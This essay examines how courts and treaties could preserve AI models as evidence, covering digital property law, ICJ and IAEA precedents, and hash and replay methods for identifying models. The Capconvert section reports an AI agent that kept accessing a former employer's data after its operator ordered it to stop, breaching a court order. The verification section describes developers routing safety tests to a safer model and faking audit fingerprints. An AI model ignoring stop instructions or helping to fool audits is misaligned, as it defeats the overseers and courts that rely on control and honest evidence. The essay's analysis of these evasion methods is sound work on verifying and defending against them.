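The UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* removed that obstacle in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 2 December 2025. Under the act, a digital thing does not fail to be property "merely because" it belongs to neither category, but it can still fail for another reason. The act does not name any qualifying asset. It leaves the boundaries to the courts, according to *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*, a notice from the Law Commission, the public body whose proposals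 led to the act.

The most likely other reason is that weights are easy to copy. The Law Commission's *Digital assets as personal property* (2024), a consultation on a draft of the act, treats "rivalrousness" as an especially helpful sign of property in digital assets. A thing is rivalrous if one person's use of it interferes with someone else's. Bitcoin is rivalrous because its owner can't spend the same coin twice. By contrast, the Commission thinks that ordinary digital files, as currently designed, cannot attract property rights.

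As with any digital file, a thief who copies a weights file can run the model while the developer continues to run it. English courts would therefore probably not treat the weights themselves as property, although none appears to have decided the point.

A developer could argue the opposite. The Law Commission lists other signs that a thing is property, including that outsiders can identify it, it is reasonably permanent, its holder can exclude others from it, and it has value. Encrypted frontier weights meet all of these. The Commission also declined to write a test into the act because it wanted judges to decide the difficult cases. And although a thief's copy does not stop the developer from using its model, it can destroy much of the model's commercial value. But that last point is an argument for protecting secrets, which English law already does without treating them as property.

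Whether a model can be frozen like a bank account matters less for preserving it, because a judge can order a developer not to delete files. The drives that hold the weights are certainly property. English rules on evidence define a document as anything that records information, so a duty to keep documents should cover a weights file.

Whether weights are property matters more when a claimant says it owns them. A developer whose weights had been stolen might want a proprietary injunction, which protects an asset the claimant says it owns. According to LexisNexis' *Proprietary asset preservation injunctions*, since April 2025 English courts have had separate model orders for freezing injunctions alone and for combined freezing and proprietary injunctions. If weights are not property, the developer would have to rely on its rights in confidential information instead.

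The best-known English decision about weights does not settle whether a model can be frozen like a bank account. In that case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image-generating model Stable Diffusion. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* explains that Getty dropped its claim about the model's training because it could not connect the training to the UK, and its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question. The main remaining copyright question was whether Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country.

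In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. She accepted that an intangible thing can be an "article" under copyright law, but found that the model's weights do not store the pictures. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her as calling the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features" that the model learned in training. She did not decide whether weights are property, whether training on the pictures was lawful, or whether a court can order a developer to keep a model.

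Getty's case against Stability AI could still affect who can ask a court for a model. UK copyright owners can ask a court to order someone to hand over infringing copies, so if weights were infringing copies, a photographer might be able to demand the model itself. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith let Getty appeal because reasonable lawyers could disagree with her. The main question in the appeal is whether a model must store a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy, according to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

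### One copy to keep and one to use

Unlike freezing a bank account, which hurts the owner by stopping them from spending the money, preserving a model usually burdens its developer very little. The developer can set one copy aside for the court and keep serving and training another.

This also makes the order easier to obtain. An applicant who had to promise to cover the developer's losses would risk paying only for some storage and a few hours of engineers' time, because the product would stay online.

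Setting a copy aside works less well for a system that updates its weights while people use it, because the version that did something harmful may no longer exist a day later. A court would have to order the developer to save the weights at regular intervals. If the weights took up two terabytes and changed every hour, a month of hourly copies would fill 1,440 terabytes. Daily copies would fill 60 terabytes but miss most versions. The developer might do better to keep one full copy and a record of every change, if its software allows that.

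The behaviour of an agent with long-term memory depends on its accumulated notes as well as its weights, and the agent may rewrite or delete those notes as it works. An expert with the right weights but last week's notes might not be able to reproduce what the agent did. The developer should therefore copy the agent's weights, notes, standing instructions and list of permitted tools at the same moment. The developer may have to pause the agent for a few minutes, because a copy made while the agent is writing could mix old and new notes.

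### *Capconvert v. Brown*

A 2026 case in California shows that pausing an agent can be difficult. Capconvert, a search marketing agency, sued its former employee Benjamin Brown and his new company, Signyl. It alleged that Brown secretly started building a competitor while still working for Capconvert, and used Capconvert's confidential information to develop Signyl's machine learning models.

Soon after Capconvert sued, the federal court in the Northern District of California issued a temporary restraining order barring the defendants from using Capconvert's information or any bots or AI agents they had developed, trained or prompted with it. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) reports that Brown then told his agent to "Stop working" and "DISABLE ALL CRONS" (its scheduled jobs), but the agent kept accessing Capconvert's data. Brown blamed a background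 process that had kept running and argued that he had not used the data himself.

On 28 July a magistrate judge found that the defendants had violated the order. The judge would not separate Brown's conduct from his agents', because the order made Brown responsible for not using any agent that had worked with the data. The judge was also unpersuaded by Brown's argument that he was a layperson, since nothing suggested that he had asked a technical expert whether his method would work.

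The record also shows why an agent's own account is poor evidence of compliance. It includes what appears to be a prompt reminding Brown's agent that it had broken its "most important rule" in February, apparently by opening Capconvert's files. But Tushnet writes in *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets* that another bot's output contradicted this. She expects that finding out what happened will take many expensive hours of lawyers' time.

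Capconvert's order was meant to stop the defendants from using information, not to preserve evidence. But a judge could easily apply the same reasoning to a preservation order. If a developer's AI agent deleted old logs during a routine clean-up, the developer would have trouble blaming the agent. The developer should remove the agent's permission to delete files rather than rely on a written instruction, which the agent might not follow. If the court also wants the agent switched off, the developer should copy its memory first.

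The wording of the restraining order would need changes before a court used it on a frontier developer. A ban on anything "developed" with a disputed model stops the developer from avoiding the order by retraining the model and renaming it. But frontier developers use their models to write code and produce training data for later ones, so the ban might cover every model the developer has made since. That would be drastic before a court has found a breach, and a duty to preserve the later models would be much easier to justify.

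### When the model may have to be destroyed

The money in a frozen bank account eventually goes to the defendant or the creditors, but a dispute about a model may end with an order to destroy it. Lawyers call this "algorithmic disgorgement", and Quinn Emanuel's *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the FTC has required it in several privacy cases. In 2021, for example, the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. The New York Times has asked for OpenAI's models trained on its articles to be destroyed.

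A milder remedy is machine unlearning, which is meant to remove the influence of particular data from a model without destroying the rest. Quinn Emanuel warns that testers can often still find traces of the removed data in some models, and that a poor attempt may help someone work out what the developer removed. A court that ordered unlearning would want an untouched copy of the original model for comparison, but that copy would still contain everything the developer had to remove.

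When a court orders a copy preserved, it should also decide when the copy will be deleted. If the order lasts "until further notice", a model that a court has condemned could stay in storage for years because nobody remembered to ask for its deletion. If the order ends too soon, an appeal court may overturn the ruling after the model has been deleted. The holder should normally keep the copy until the final appeal is decided, then delete it along with any backups and decryption keys. If the developer wins, it can keep its own model, but any extra copy made for the case should still be deleted. The court can keep the hash and the test results, which nobody can use to run the model.

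Before anyone deletes the last copy of a model, the court should also check whether another case needs it. If the New York Times won a deletion order that covered GPT-4o, carrying it out immediately would destroy the best evidence in the lawsuits over the deaths of Adam Raine and others. The judge in the copyright case could order OpenAI to stop using the model at once but delay the deletion until the families' cases were over.

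## Can an international body seal evidence inside a state?

A judge in New York or London can make a developer keep a model because the judge can punish the developer for deleting it. The threat of punishment does little against a foreign state, or against a developer whose government protects it. An international court may be able to order the state to seal or preserve the evidence. Inspectors may be able to agree with the state that monitoring equipment will keep recording, even if they can't yet see the results. They may also be able to watch the exits of a suspect site until they can enter. All of these methods leave the evidence on the state's territory, and usually in its possession.

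### The raid on Timor-Leste's lawyer

On 3 December 2013, officers of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), Australia's domestic intelligence agency, searched the Canberra office of a lawyer for Timor-Leste and took papers and electronic data. Timor-Leste, a small country north of Australia, was in arbitration with Australia over the oil and gas under the Timor Sea. Australia's Attorney-General had issued the warrant, saying the material contained intelligence about national security. Some of it was Timor-Leste's correspondence with its lawyers about the arbitration, so Australia now held its opponent's legal advice.

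Timor-Leste sued Australia on 17 December at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles legal disputes between states, and asked for provisional measures the same day. It wanted Australia to seal all the material immediately and hand it to the Court. It also asked for a list of everyone who had learned what the material contained, a list of all copies within five days, the destruction of those copies, and a promise that Australia would not intercept Timor-Leste's conversations with its lawyers.

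The Court's president, Peter Tomka, wrote to Australia the next day. The Court's rules let the president call on a state, before any hearing, to act so that a later order can still take effect. Such a letter is usually understood as a request, but on 23 December the Attorney-General told ASIO to seal the material until the hearing was over. Australia's lawyers later told the Court that ASIO had not inspected any of it. No independent party could confirm what had happened in the 20 days between the raid and the instruction.

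The full Court made its order on 3 March 2014, 76 days after the request. Logs that a developer keeps for only 30 days would be lost in that time, so for AI evidence the president's letter could matter more than the order.

### What Timor-Leste had to show

In the ICJ's *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2014), the judges applied four conditions:

- **Prima facie jurisdiction.** The Court must appear, at first sight, to have power over the dispute. Both states had filed declarations accepting its jurisdiction, and Australia did not contest the point at this stage.
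- **Plausible rights.** The rights that the applicant claims must be at least plausible. The judges thought that a state in an arbitration could plausibly claim a right to prepare its case, and talk to its lawyers, without interference from its opponent.
- **A link to the measures.** The measures must protect those particular rights. Keeping Australia out of the papers would protect their confidentiality.
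- **An imminent risk of irreparable prejudice.** There must be a real risk that the rights will suffer lasting harm before the final decision. Once Australia's negotiators had read the advice, no later judgment could make them forget it.

Plausibility is a much lower standard than the "extremely strong" case English judges require for a search order. The two states argued mainly about the fourth condition, because Australia had made a formal promise.

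On 21 January 2014, during the hearing, Australia's Attorney-General gave a written undertaking that no part of the government would use the material for any purpose connected with the Timor Sea negotiations, the arbitration or the ICJ case. The Court presumed that Australia would keep its word. But the undertaking allowed the government to use the material for "national security purposes", including prosecutions, and the judges reasoned that officials who read it for those purposes might pass on what they had learned. Australia's promise to keep the material sealed also lasted only until the Court ruled on the request. The Court concluded that the undertaking reduced the risk but did not remove it.

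The Court voted 12 to 4 to order Australia to "keep under seal the seized documents and electronic data and any copies thereof". By the same vote, it ordered Australia to ensure that nobody used the contents to Timor-Leste's disadvantage. It also voted 15 to 1 to forbid Australia to interfere in Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. Ian Callinan, the judge Australia had appointed for the case, cast the only vote against that measure.

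According to the ICJ's summary of the judges' separate opinions, Judge Christopher Greenwood thought Australia's undertaking left no imminent risk, and complained that the majority had not considered Australia's right to prosecute crimes and protect its officials. Judges Kenneth Keith and Joan Donoghue also thought the undertaking was enough. The four judges who voted against sealing came from Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which share intelligence with one another, although their stated reasons were about the undertaking.

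A state accused of crossing a red line could easily do likewise and promise to preserve a model "subject to national security". The majority's reasoning would help the accuser, because such an exception was the main weakness in Australia's undertaking. A promise without exceptions might well persuade the Court that no order was necessary. The accuser would then lose little, since a formal promise to the Court also binds the state that makes it.

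### Sealed, but in Australia's custody

Timor-Leste's main request was for the Court to take custody of the material. The Court did not grant it, explaining only that the measures it chose "need not be identical to those requested". Judge Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade voted for the order but argued that the Court should have held the material at its seat in The Hague instead of relying on a promise from the state that had seized it. None of the other four judges who wrote opinions took that view.

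The Court also declined to order Australia to list who had read the documents and what copies existed, and it did not require anyone from outside Australia to inspect the seals. Timor-Leste therefore had to trust that Australia had sealed every copy. Under Wang's order, the New York Times had to place similar trust in OpenAI, but it could question an OpenAI employee under oath.

The dispute ended without a ruling on the raid. In September 2014, the two states asked the Court to postpone the main hearing so they could negotiate. In March 2015, Australia said it wanted to return the material, which it could not do without the Court's permission. In a second order under the same title, the ICJ (2015) allowed Australia to return everything, still sealed, under the supervision of a Timorese representative.

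Australia returned the material on 12 May 2015, and Timor-Leste dropped the case. According to the ICJ's *Case removed from the Court's List at the request of Timor-Leste* (2015), Timor-Leste took the return as an implicit admission that Australia had violated its rights. The Australian Government's *Timor-Leste* (2015) states that Australia made no such admission.

Timor-Leste v. Australia is an imperfect precedent for preserving evidence because the seal protected confidentiality. Timor-Leste feared that Australia would read the papers, and even asked the Court to have the copies destroyed. In a dispute about a model, the developer or state holding the files already knows what is in them and may want to delete them, which a seal does not prevent.

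The case ended with Australia returning the sealed material to its owner, as Timor-Leste wanted. A similar ending would also be a poor result for an AI treaty. If two governments settled a dispute about a dangerous model and its developer got the sealed copy back untested, other countries would never learn whether anybody had crossed the red line. A treaty could prevent this by requiring its other members' approval before a settlement could end the preservation.

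Still, the Court ordered a state to seal electronic data on its own territory that its intelligence agency had seized under domestic law, despite objections based on national security. That order would make it hard for a state to argue that an international court should not make orders about secret files.

### Myanmar's order to preserve evidence

The ICJ's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2020) is a closer precedent, because the Court ordered the accused state to keep evidence of its own alleged crimes. The Gambia sued Myanmar in November 2019, alleging genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. On 23 January 2020, the Court ordered Myanmar to "take effective measures to prevent the destruction and ensure the preservation of evidence" (quoted in Fietta's *ICJ indicates provisional measures in The Gambia v. Myanmar*). BusinessLIVE's *International Court of Justice tells Myanmar to protect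 Rohingya* (2020) reports that all 17 judges agreed, including the one Myanmar had chosen.

The Court also ordered Myanmar to report on its compliance after four months and then every six months, a safeguard that Timor-Leste never got. This went further than The Gambia had requested, according to The Irrawaddy's *Top UN Court Orders Myanmar to Protect Rohingya Rights, End Genocide*. But the reports came from Myanmar itself, and the judges declined The Gambia's request to make it give UN investigators access.

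The violence did not directly affect The Gambia, but the Court let it sue because every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in the others' compliance. A treaty on AI could adopt the same principle and let any member ask for a model to be preserved without first showing that the model had harmed it.

The order did not work. On 19 November 2026, almost seven years later, the Court held that Myanmar had committed genocide and had also violated its duty to preserve evidence, according to *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar* by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that collects evidence of serious crimes there.

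Myanmar still lost *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) because The Gambia had other evidence. The ICJ weighed witness testimony and the reports of two UN investigations, as well as Myanmar's failure to cooperate. Survivors can describe an attack on a village, and satellites can photograph the ruins. But if a state deletes the only copy of a secret model, there may be no comparable evidence of what the model could do. A model that the public has used is easier to investigate because its users may have kept their conversations.

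International judges can compensate for some missing evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held that when one state exclusively controls the territory where the evidence is, its opponent may rely more freely on inferences and circumstantial evidence. This rule is weaker than the adverse inference an American judge can draw, because the Court did not presume that the missing evidence would have hurt the state that controlled it. Neither kind of inference can show what a deleted model could do.

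### States must obey, but only if they have consented

For decades, lawyers disagreed about whether states had to obey provisional measures from the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The Court's statute says that it may "indicate" measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice. The ICJ settled the question in *LaGrand*, a case between Germany and the United States.

On 2 March 1999, Germany asked the ICJ to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the authorities had not told of his right to contact his consulate. The next day, without a hearing, the Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to stop the execution, but Arizona executed him later that day. In 2001, the Court held that such orders, called provisional measures, are binding and that the United States had violated this one. It reasoned that it could not do its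 job if states were free to destroy the rights in dispute while a case was pending.

*LaGrand* shows that the Court can act within a day, which would be fast enough to save most logs. But a binding order may not be enough. The US government passed the order on to Arizona's governor but did little else to stop the execution. A government ordered to preserve a private company's model could face a similar difficulty if domestic law gave it no quick way to make the company comply. An AI treaty should therefore require each member to pass a law that lets it freeze a developer's files on the day an order arrives.

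The International Court of Justice has no power over a state that has not consented to its jurisdiction. A state can consent by filing a general declaration, as Australia and Timor-Leste did, by joining a treaty that sends disputes to the Court, as Myanmar did with the Genocide Convention, or by agreeing to a particular case. The United States withdrew its general declaration in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never made one. Most frontier developers are based in these two countries.

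Existing agreements on AI do not give an international body the power to order a state to preserve evidence. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, leaves its members to settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. If one member suspected another of a breach, the ICJ could order the other to preserve evidence only if both had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in some other way.

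Only states can be parties to an ICJ case, so Australia could not have sued OpenAI there over the Medicare breach. It could have sued only the United States, and would have needed a treaty under which both countries had agreed to send such a dispute to the Court. No such treaty appears to exist.

The Court has no police to make a state obey its orders. It notifies the UN Security Council of its provisional measures, and *Letter dated 24 January 2020 from the Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2020) passed on the Myanmar order the day after the Court made it. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto them.

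### What arbitrators can order

Arbitration can reach companies as well as states. Many countries base their arbitration laws on the Model Law written by UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law. Since 2006, Article 17(2)(d) of the Model Law has let arbitrators order a party to preserve evidence that may be "relevant and material" to the dispute.

An arbitrators' order to preserve evidence is one of the easiest preservation orders to get. For most interim measures under the Model Law, the applicant must show that it has a reasonable chance of winning and that, without the measure, it would suffer harm that money could not adequately repair and that outweighs the harm to the other side. When the applicant only wants evidence preserved, the arbitrators can relax these requirements as far as they think appropriate. They can also make a preliminary order without warning the other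 side. National courts can enforce the interim measure but not the preliminary order, which lasts at most 20 days.

A government that buys a frontier model could put a red line and an arbitration clause in the contract. If it later suspected a breach, it could ask the arbitrators to order the developer to keep the model's weights, without involving the developer's home state. The public would gain less from this, because arbitrations are usually confidential.

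Arbitrators can't give orders to outsiders, such as the cloud company that stores the weights, and they can't act until somebody has appointed them, which often takes weeks. Some arbitration institutions will appoint an emergency arbitrator within a day or two. Where none is available, the applicant would have to start with a national court.

### Iran's cameras

Nuclear inspectors have more experience than judges with evidence under a state's control. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extra monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. In December 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law to end the extra monitoring if the sanctions stayed in place.

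The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) reports that on 21 February 2021, two days before the extra monitoring was due to stop, the Agency and Iran agreed that the Agency would continue its "necessary" monitoring for up to three months, as detailed in a technical annex. Iran announced that the cameras would keep recording but that Iran would hold the data. It would hand over the recordings if the United States lifted its sanctions within the three months, and would otherwise erase them.

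The compromise preserved evidence without giving anybody outside Iran access to it. If diplomats revived the 2015 agreement, the inspectors could watch the recordings and reconstruct what happened in the months they had missed, which would have been impossible if the cameras had stopped.

On 24 May, the two sides extended the arrangement by one month, to 24 June. The Agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, wrote to Iran on 17 June to ask what would happen after that. Iran had not replied by 25 June. On 27 June, the speaker of Iran's parliament said that Iran would never give the Agency the recordings.

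A more serious problem began on 23 June, the day before the extension ran out, when somebody attacked a workshop at Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran blamed Israel. The attack destroyed one of the Agency's four cameras there and badly damaged another, and Iran then removed all four. When Iran showed the cameras to inspectors in September, the storage medium from the destroyed one was missing. Grossi later called its disappearance very strange. The Agency had no way to find out whether the attack had destroyed it or somebody had taken it.

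On 12 September, Iran agreed to let inspectors service the equipment and replace its storage media, which would otherwise have filled up. The used media would stay in Iran under joint Iranian and Agency seals, so that neither side could open them secretly. The inspectors serviced the equipment at the other sites later that month, but Iran did not let them into the Karaj workshop.

Iranian officials said they suspected that the attackers had used the Agency's cameras. To address this, the IAEA agreed in a second deal, on 15 December, to give Iran a sample camera for its security and judicial officials to examine while inspectors watched. Iran agreed to let the Agency install new cameras in the workshop by the end of the month. The Agency installed them, but it had no recordings from Karaj for the six months before that.

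The arrangement collapsed in June 2022, when the IAEA's governing board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites and Iran responded by removing 27 of the Agency's cameras. The Agency appears never to have received the recordings made since February 2021. It has since said that it can no longer reconstruct a full account of Iran's centrifuge production. It is unclear whether all the recordings still exist, especially after the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

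Iran promised to hand over the recordings only if the US lifted sanctions, which neither the Agency nor any judge could bring about. This let Iran use the recordings as leverage. An agreement about AI should instead tie the release of recordings to an adjudicator's decision, though a state that held the only copy could still refuse to hand it over.

The practice of providing a sample camera is worth copying in data centres, where developers would have good reason to fear that monitoring equipment could help somebody steal their weights. An inspectorate could bring several identical devices and let the developer choose one to take apart before the inspectors installed the rest.

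### Guarding the exits

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a procedure for the days between an accusation and an inspection. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. The treaty's governing council can stop a demand it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

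Under the Convention, the accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. Within 12 hours of their arrival, it must start recording every vehicle that leaves the suspect site. It must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival. From then on, they can film the exits, keep their own log of traffic and search departing vehicles, but not people or private cars. Meanwhile, the two sides negotiate over what the inspectors may see. The state must let them inside within 108 hours of landing, which can be up to five days after it first heard of the inspection if it got the minimum notice.

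The wait makes sense for chemical weapons. A state would struggle to move tonnes of poison past the inspectors, and destroying it in a few days would be dangerous and would probably leave traces. No member appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection, so the procedure has had no real test.

Once the inspectors are inside, the accused state may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers to protect its secrets. This hides little that matters to the inspection of a chemical plant, but the same rule would be awkward for AI because logging off computers in a data centre could end the processes the inspectors came to examine.

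### Using these methods at a data centre

Suppose a treaty limits the computation its members may use to train a single model, and one member suspects another of exceeding the limit at a large data centre. Each method would preserve different evidence.

| Method | When it would start | What it could preserve | How the accused state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to seal or preserve | After a request; 76 days in the Timor-Leste case, one day in *LaGrand* | Weights, checkpoints and logs | Delete the files and deny that they existed |
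| Agreed recording without access | Before anybody suspects a breach, if the treaty requires it | A history of power use, network traffic and the chips' activity | Refuse to release the recordings, or erase them |
| Perimeter control | Within a day or two of the inspectors' arrival | Chips and other heavy equipment | Delete files inside the site, or send them out over the network |

Perimeter control would be the least useful measure for preserving a model. The state could delete the weights while inspectors monitored the exits, since deletion doesn't require anything to leave the site. An employee could also carry the weights out on a few drives in a pocket, because the inspectors are not allowed to search people. If the inspectors also monitored the network cables, the operator could send the files slowly. Sending two terabytes of weights over 108 hours takes a connection of only about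 41 megabits per second, which many homes have. The inspectors could cut the cables, but that would also cut off any customers who relied on the data centre.

Guarding the exits would be much better at keeping the hardware in place. A full rack of modern AI chips can weigh more than a tonne, and moving thousands of them takes many trucks. Experts could use the number and type of chips to calculate the most computation the site could have done in a given period. If that was below the treaty's limit, the accusation against that site would fail.

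Of the three, only a preservation order directly covers the weights. Recordings could help the accuser describe an undeclared training run well enough to get such an order. If they showed that most of the chips had worked together on one job from February to May, a court could order the state to keep the checkpoints from that job. The state could still delete them, but it would have trouble denying that it had trained a model.

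Recording also deals with the delay, because equipment installed beforehand could capture short-lived evidence such as chip activity. The treaty would have to require the equipment from the start, because a state already under suspicion would have little reason to agree to it. Experts would also need a way to check that the recordings were genuine and matched a particular model.

The most important change from the Iranian arrangement would be to keep a second, encrypted copy of the recordings outside the accused state. Iran could withhold the recordings because all the storage media were on its territory. States would probably accept this for recordings of power use and chip activity more readily than for weights, because a thief could not use such recordings to run the model. The decryption key could be split so that neither the state nor the inspectors could read the copy alone, and the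 treaty could require the state to supply its part when an adjudicator ordered it to. A state that refused would at least be unable to erase the evidence, and its refusal would be public.

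## How can anyone prove the preserved model is the right one?

An order can make a developer keep a model, but the developer still chooses which file to hand over. A dishonest developer could supply a version retrained to remove the forbidden ability, along with a clean, authentic log from that version. Honest mistakes are probably more common, since one name, such as "GPT-4o", can refer to several versions.

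An expert witness would have to prove that nobody has changed the file since an official sealed it, that this model produced the behaviour in dispute, and that the developer trained it the way its records describe. Each point needs its own evidence, because an unchanged file can still be the wrong model.

### Has anyone changed the file?

An expert can answer this with a hash, the digital fingerprint of a file. A SHA-256 hash, a widely used kind, is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file, and nobody has publicly shown a way to make two different files with the same hash. If an official writes down a model's hash when sealing it, and the file produced in court two years later has the same hash, it is the same file.

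A hash tree, or Merkle tree, covers many files with a single hash. For example, a developer with checkpoints from January, February, March and April hashes each one to get J, F, M and A. It joins J and F and hashes the pair to get JF, then does the same with M and A to get MA. It then joins JF and MA and hashes them to get a single string, the root. The developer sends only the root to the court or regulator.

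If the March checkpoint later matters, the developer hands it over with two hashes, A and JF. An expert hashes the checkpoint to get M, combines M with A to get MA, and combines JF with MA. If the result matches the root, the March checkpoint was in the original set. The expert doesn't have to see the other three checkpoints. For a million files, the developer would supply only 20 hashes.

A hash contains no date, so an outside service should add one. The developer sends the root hash to the service, which attaches the time and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature. The service learns nothing useful about the model, because nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. Many log entries, however, are short and predictable, so someone could hash likely entries until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each entry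 before hashing it.

A hash made after a preservation order arrives proves only that nobody has changed the file since the hash was made. The developer could have replaced the model before then. A hash deposited on the day of release is much stronger evidence, because the developer committed to a file before it knew what it would be accused of or which ability it would want to remove.

Early hashes also protect honest developers. Nothing suggests that OpenAI altered the records of its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal. If OpenAI had lodged a hash of the model and the logs that day, it could prove that they hadn't been changed since. A hash made 83 days later, when it emailed Services Australia, could not rule out changes made before then.

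A developer could still lodge hashes of a dangerous model and a harmless one, then produce whichever model suited it, so it should have to state which hash belongs to which version when it lodges them. Saving the same weights in another format or at lower precision changes the hash, so an order should cover the exact files that the developer's servers loaded.

### Is it the model that ran?

A matching hash does not connect a file to anything the model did. Making that connection would require the model version attestation that Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose, which would also cover the configuration, retrieval store and surrounding software at the time the model acted. They call this a missing capability because investigators of ordinary computer crime can re-examine their own copy of a disk, but an outsider usually has no copy of the model. The EU's AI Act does not define such a link.

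The configuration matters because the right weights can come with misleading code. Baker and colleagues describe an attack in which the developer's code passes safety-related questions to a safer model. An expert who tested the system through that code would see only the safer model's answers to those questions.

AI chips could create the link as the model runs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code. It would hash the weights and the code, and an investigator could compare that hash with the preserved file's. They rate the method's feasibility as medium, estimate that it is one to four years away, and are unsure whether existing chips are secure enough. A defence lawyer could challenge the hash by citing known vulnerabilities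 in such chips. Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind.

Without evidence from the chips, an expert has to identify the model from its outputs. Researchers have developed tests for this, mainly to help customers who suspect that a provider is secretly serving them a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines how several tests perform against providers who try to evade them. The tests range from asking a model what it is to comparing its probabilities for each word. One way to evade them is to use the cheaper model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this with prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so the provider can't recognise the test and switch back to the real model. The test checks whether each answer ranks where it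 should among answers from a trusted copy.

In a lawsuit, there may be no trusted copy, because the parties dispute whether the preserved model is the real one. An expert could instead treat the preserved model as the reference and check whether it plausibly produced the old outputs. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method that might work here, because it scores existing answers directly under the claimed model and needs only one answer per prompt. The paper also cites research showing that a provider can fake the "fingerprints" that some other tests check for.

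The most detailed results are in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest result. The noise is generated from a starting number called a seed. An expert who knows the seed can recreate the noise, run the preserved model over the recorded text, and see which token it would have picked at each point.

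When Karvonen and colleagues did this with honest copies of three open models, the largest with 30 billion weights, more than 98% of the tokens matched. They then tested the method on models with altered settings. It detected a heavily compressed version within 300 tokens, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. If the provider had also saved small samples of the model's internal activity, two tokens were enough to detect the heavy compression.

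These results are encouraging, but the main experiments did not include a model retrained to hide an ability. Such a model might answer most questions almost exactly as it did before retraining, so the expert should test the preserved model on the outputs from the incident rather than on a random sample.

A more serious problem is that a harmless model will perfectly match a log it generated itself. The test can show that the model and log belong together, but not that either is genuine. The expert therefore needs at least one record that the developer did not control, such as a user's saved conversation or, in the Medicare case, Services Australia's own record of the agent's requests.

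Outsiders rarely know the seed. Without it, an expert can still measure how likely the preserved model was to write the text, but Karvonen and colleagues estimate that detecting changes such as compression then takes five to ten times as much text as it does with the seed. The test without the seed is also easier to fool, and it did little better than chance when they adjusted an altered model's randomness setting until its average likelihood matched the original's. A law that requires logs should therefore also require seeds, which take up almost no space.

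### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A developer could not rule out the preserved model just by showing that it fails to reproduce the disputed output, because the same model often gives different answers to the same prompt. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, researchers gave a large model the same prompt 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers.

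Rounding can make the same model give different answers to the same prompt. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add many terms in parallel, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many other users' requests the server is handling. A tiny difference in the result can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may change too.

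Other people's requests can also change how a "mixture of experts" model processes a token. The model sends each token to a few of its specialised parts, and if other requests have filled one part, the token may go elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to exact repetition and a way to remove each. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list other conditions that a replay may depend on. The two lists together suggest what a preservation order should cover besides the weights.

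| What can change the output | What to save or do |
|---|---|
| Deliberate randomness | The seed and sampling settings |
| Rounding | The chip type, software versions and numerical precision; or use whole-number arithmetic, which avoids the problem |
| Other users' requests | The whole batch of requests |
| Hidden instructions, preprocessing, routing between models | The full text that reached the model, the code and the routing decisions |
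| Retrieved documents | A dated snapshot of the retrieval store |
| An agent's tools | Every command, every response and the agent's notes |
| Rare chip faults | Repeat any run that gives a surprising result |

*Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) treats outputs as perfectly repeatable if the seed, software and chip design are the same. The 80 different answers suggest that this is too optimistic for a busy server. Saving the whole batch would help, but it would also preserve prompts from people unconnected to the dispute, raising the same privacy problems as the order to keep ChatGPT's logs. A better option for future cases is software that gives the same result whatever else is in the batch. Karvonen and colleagues report that such software exists and works as long as the chips and the rest of the system don't change.

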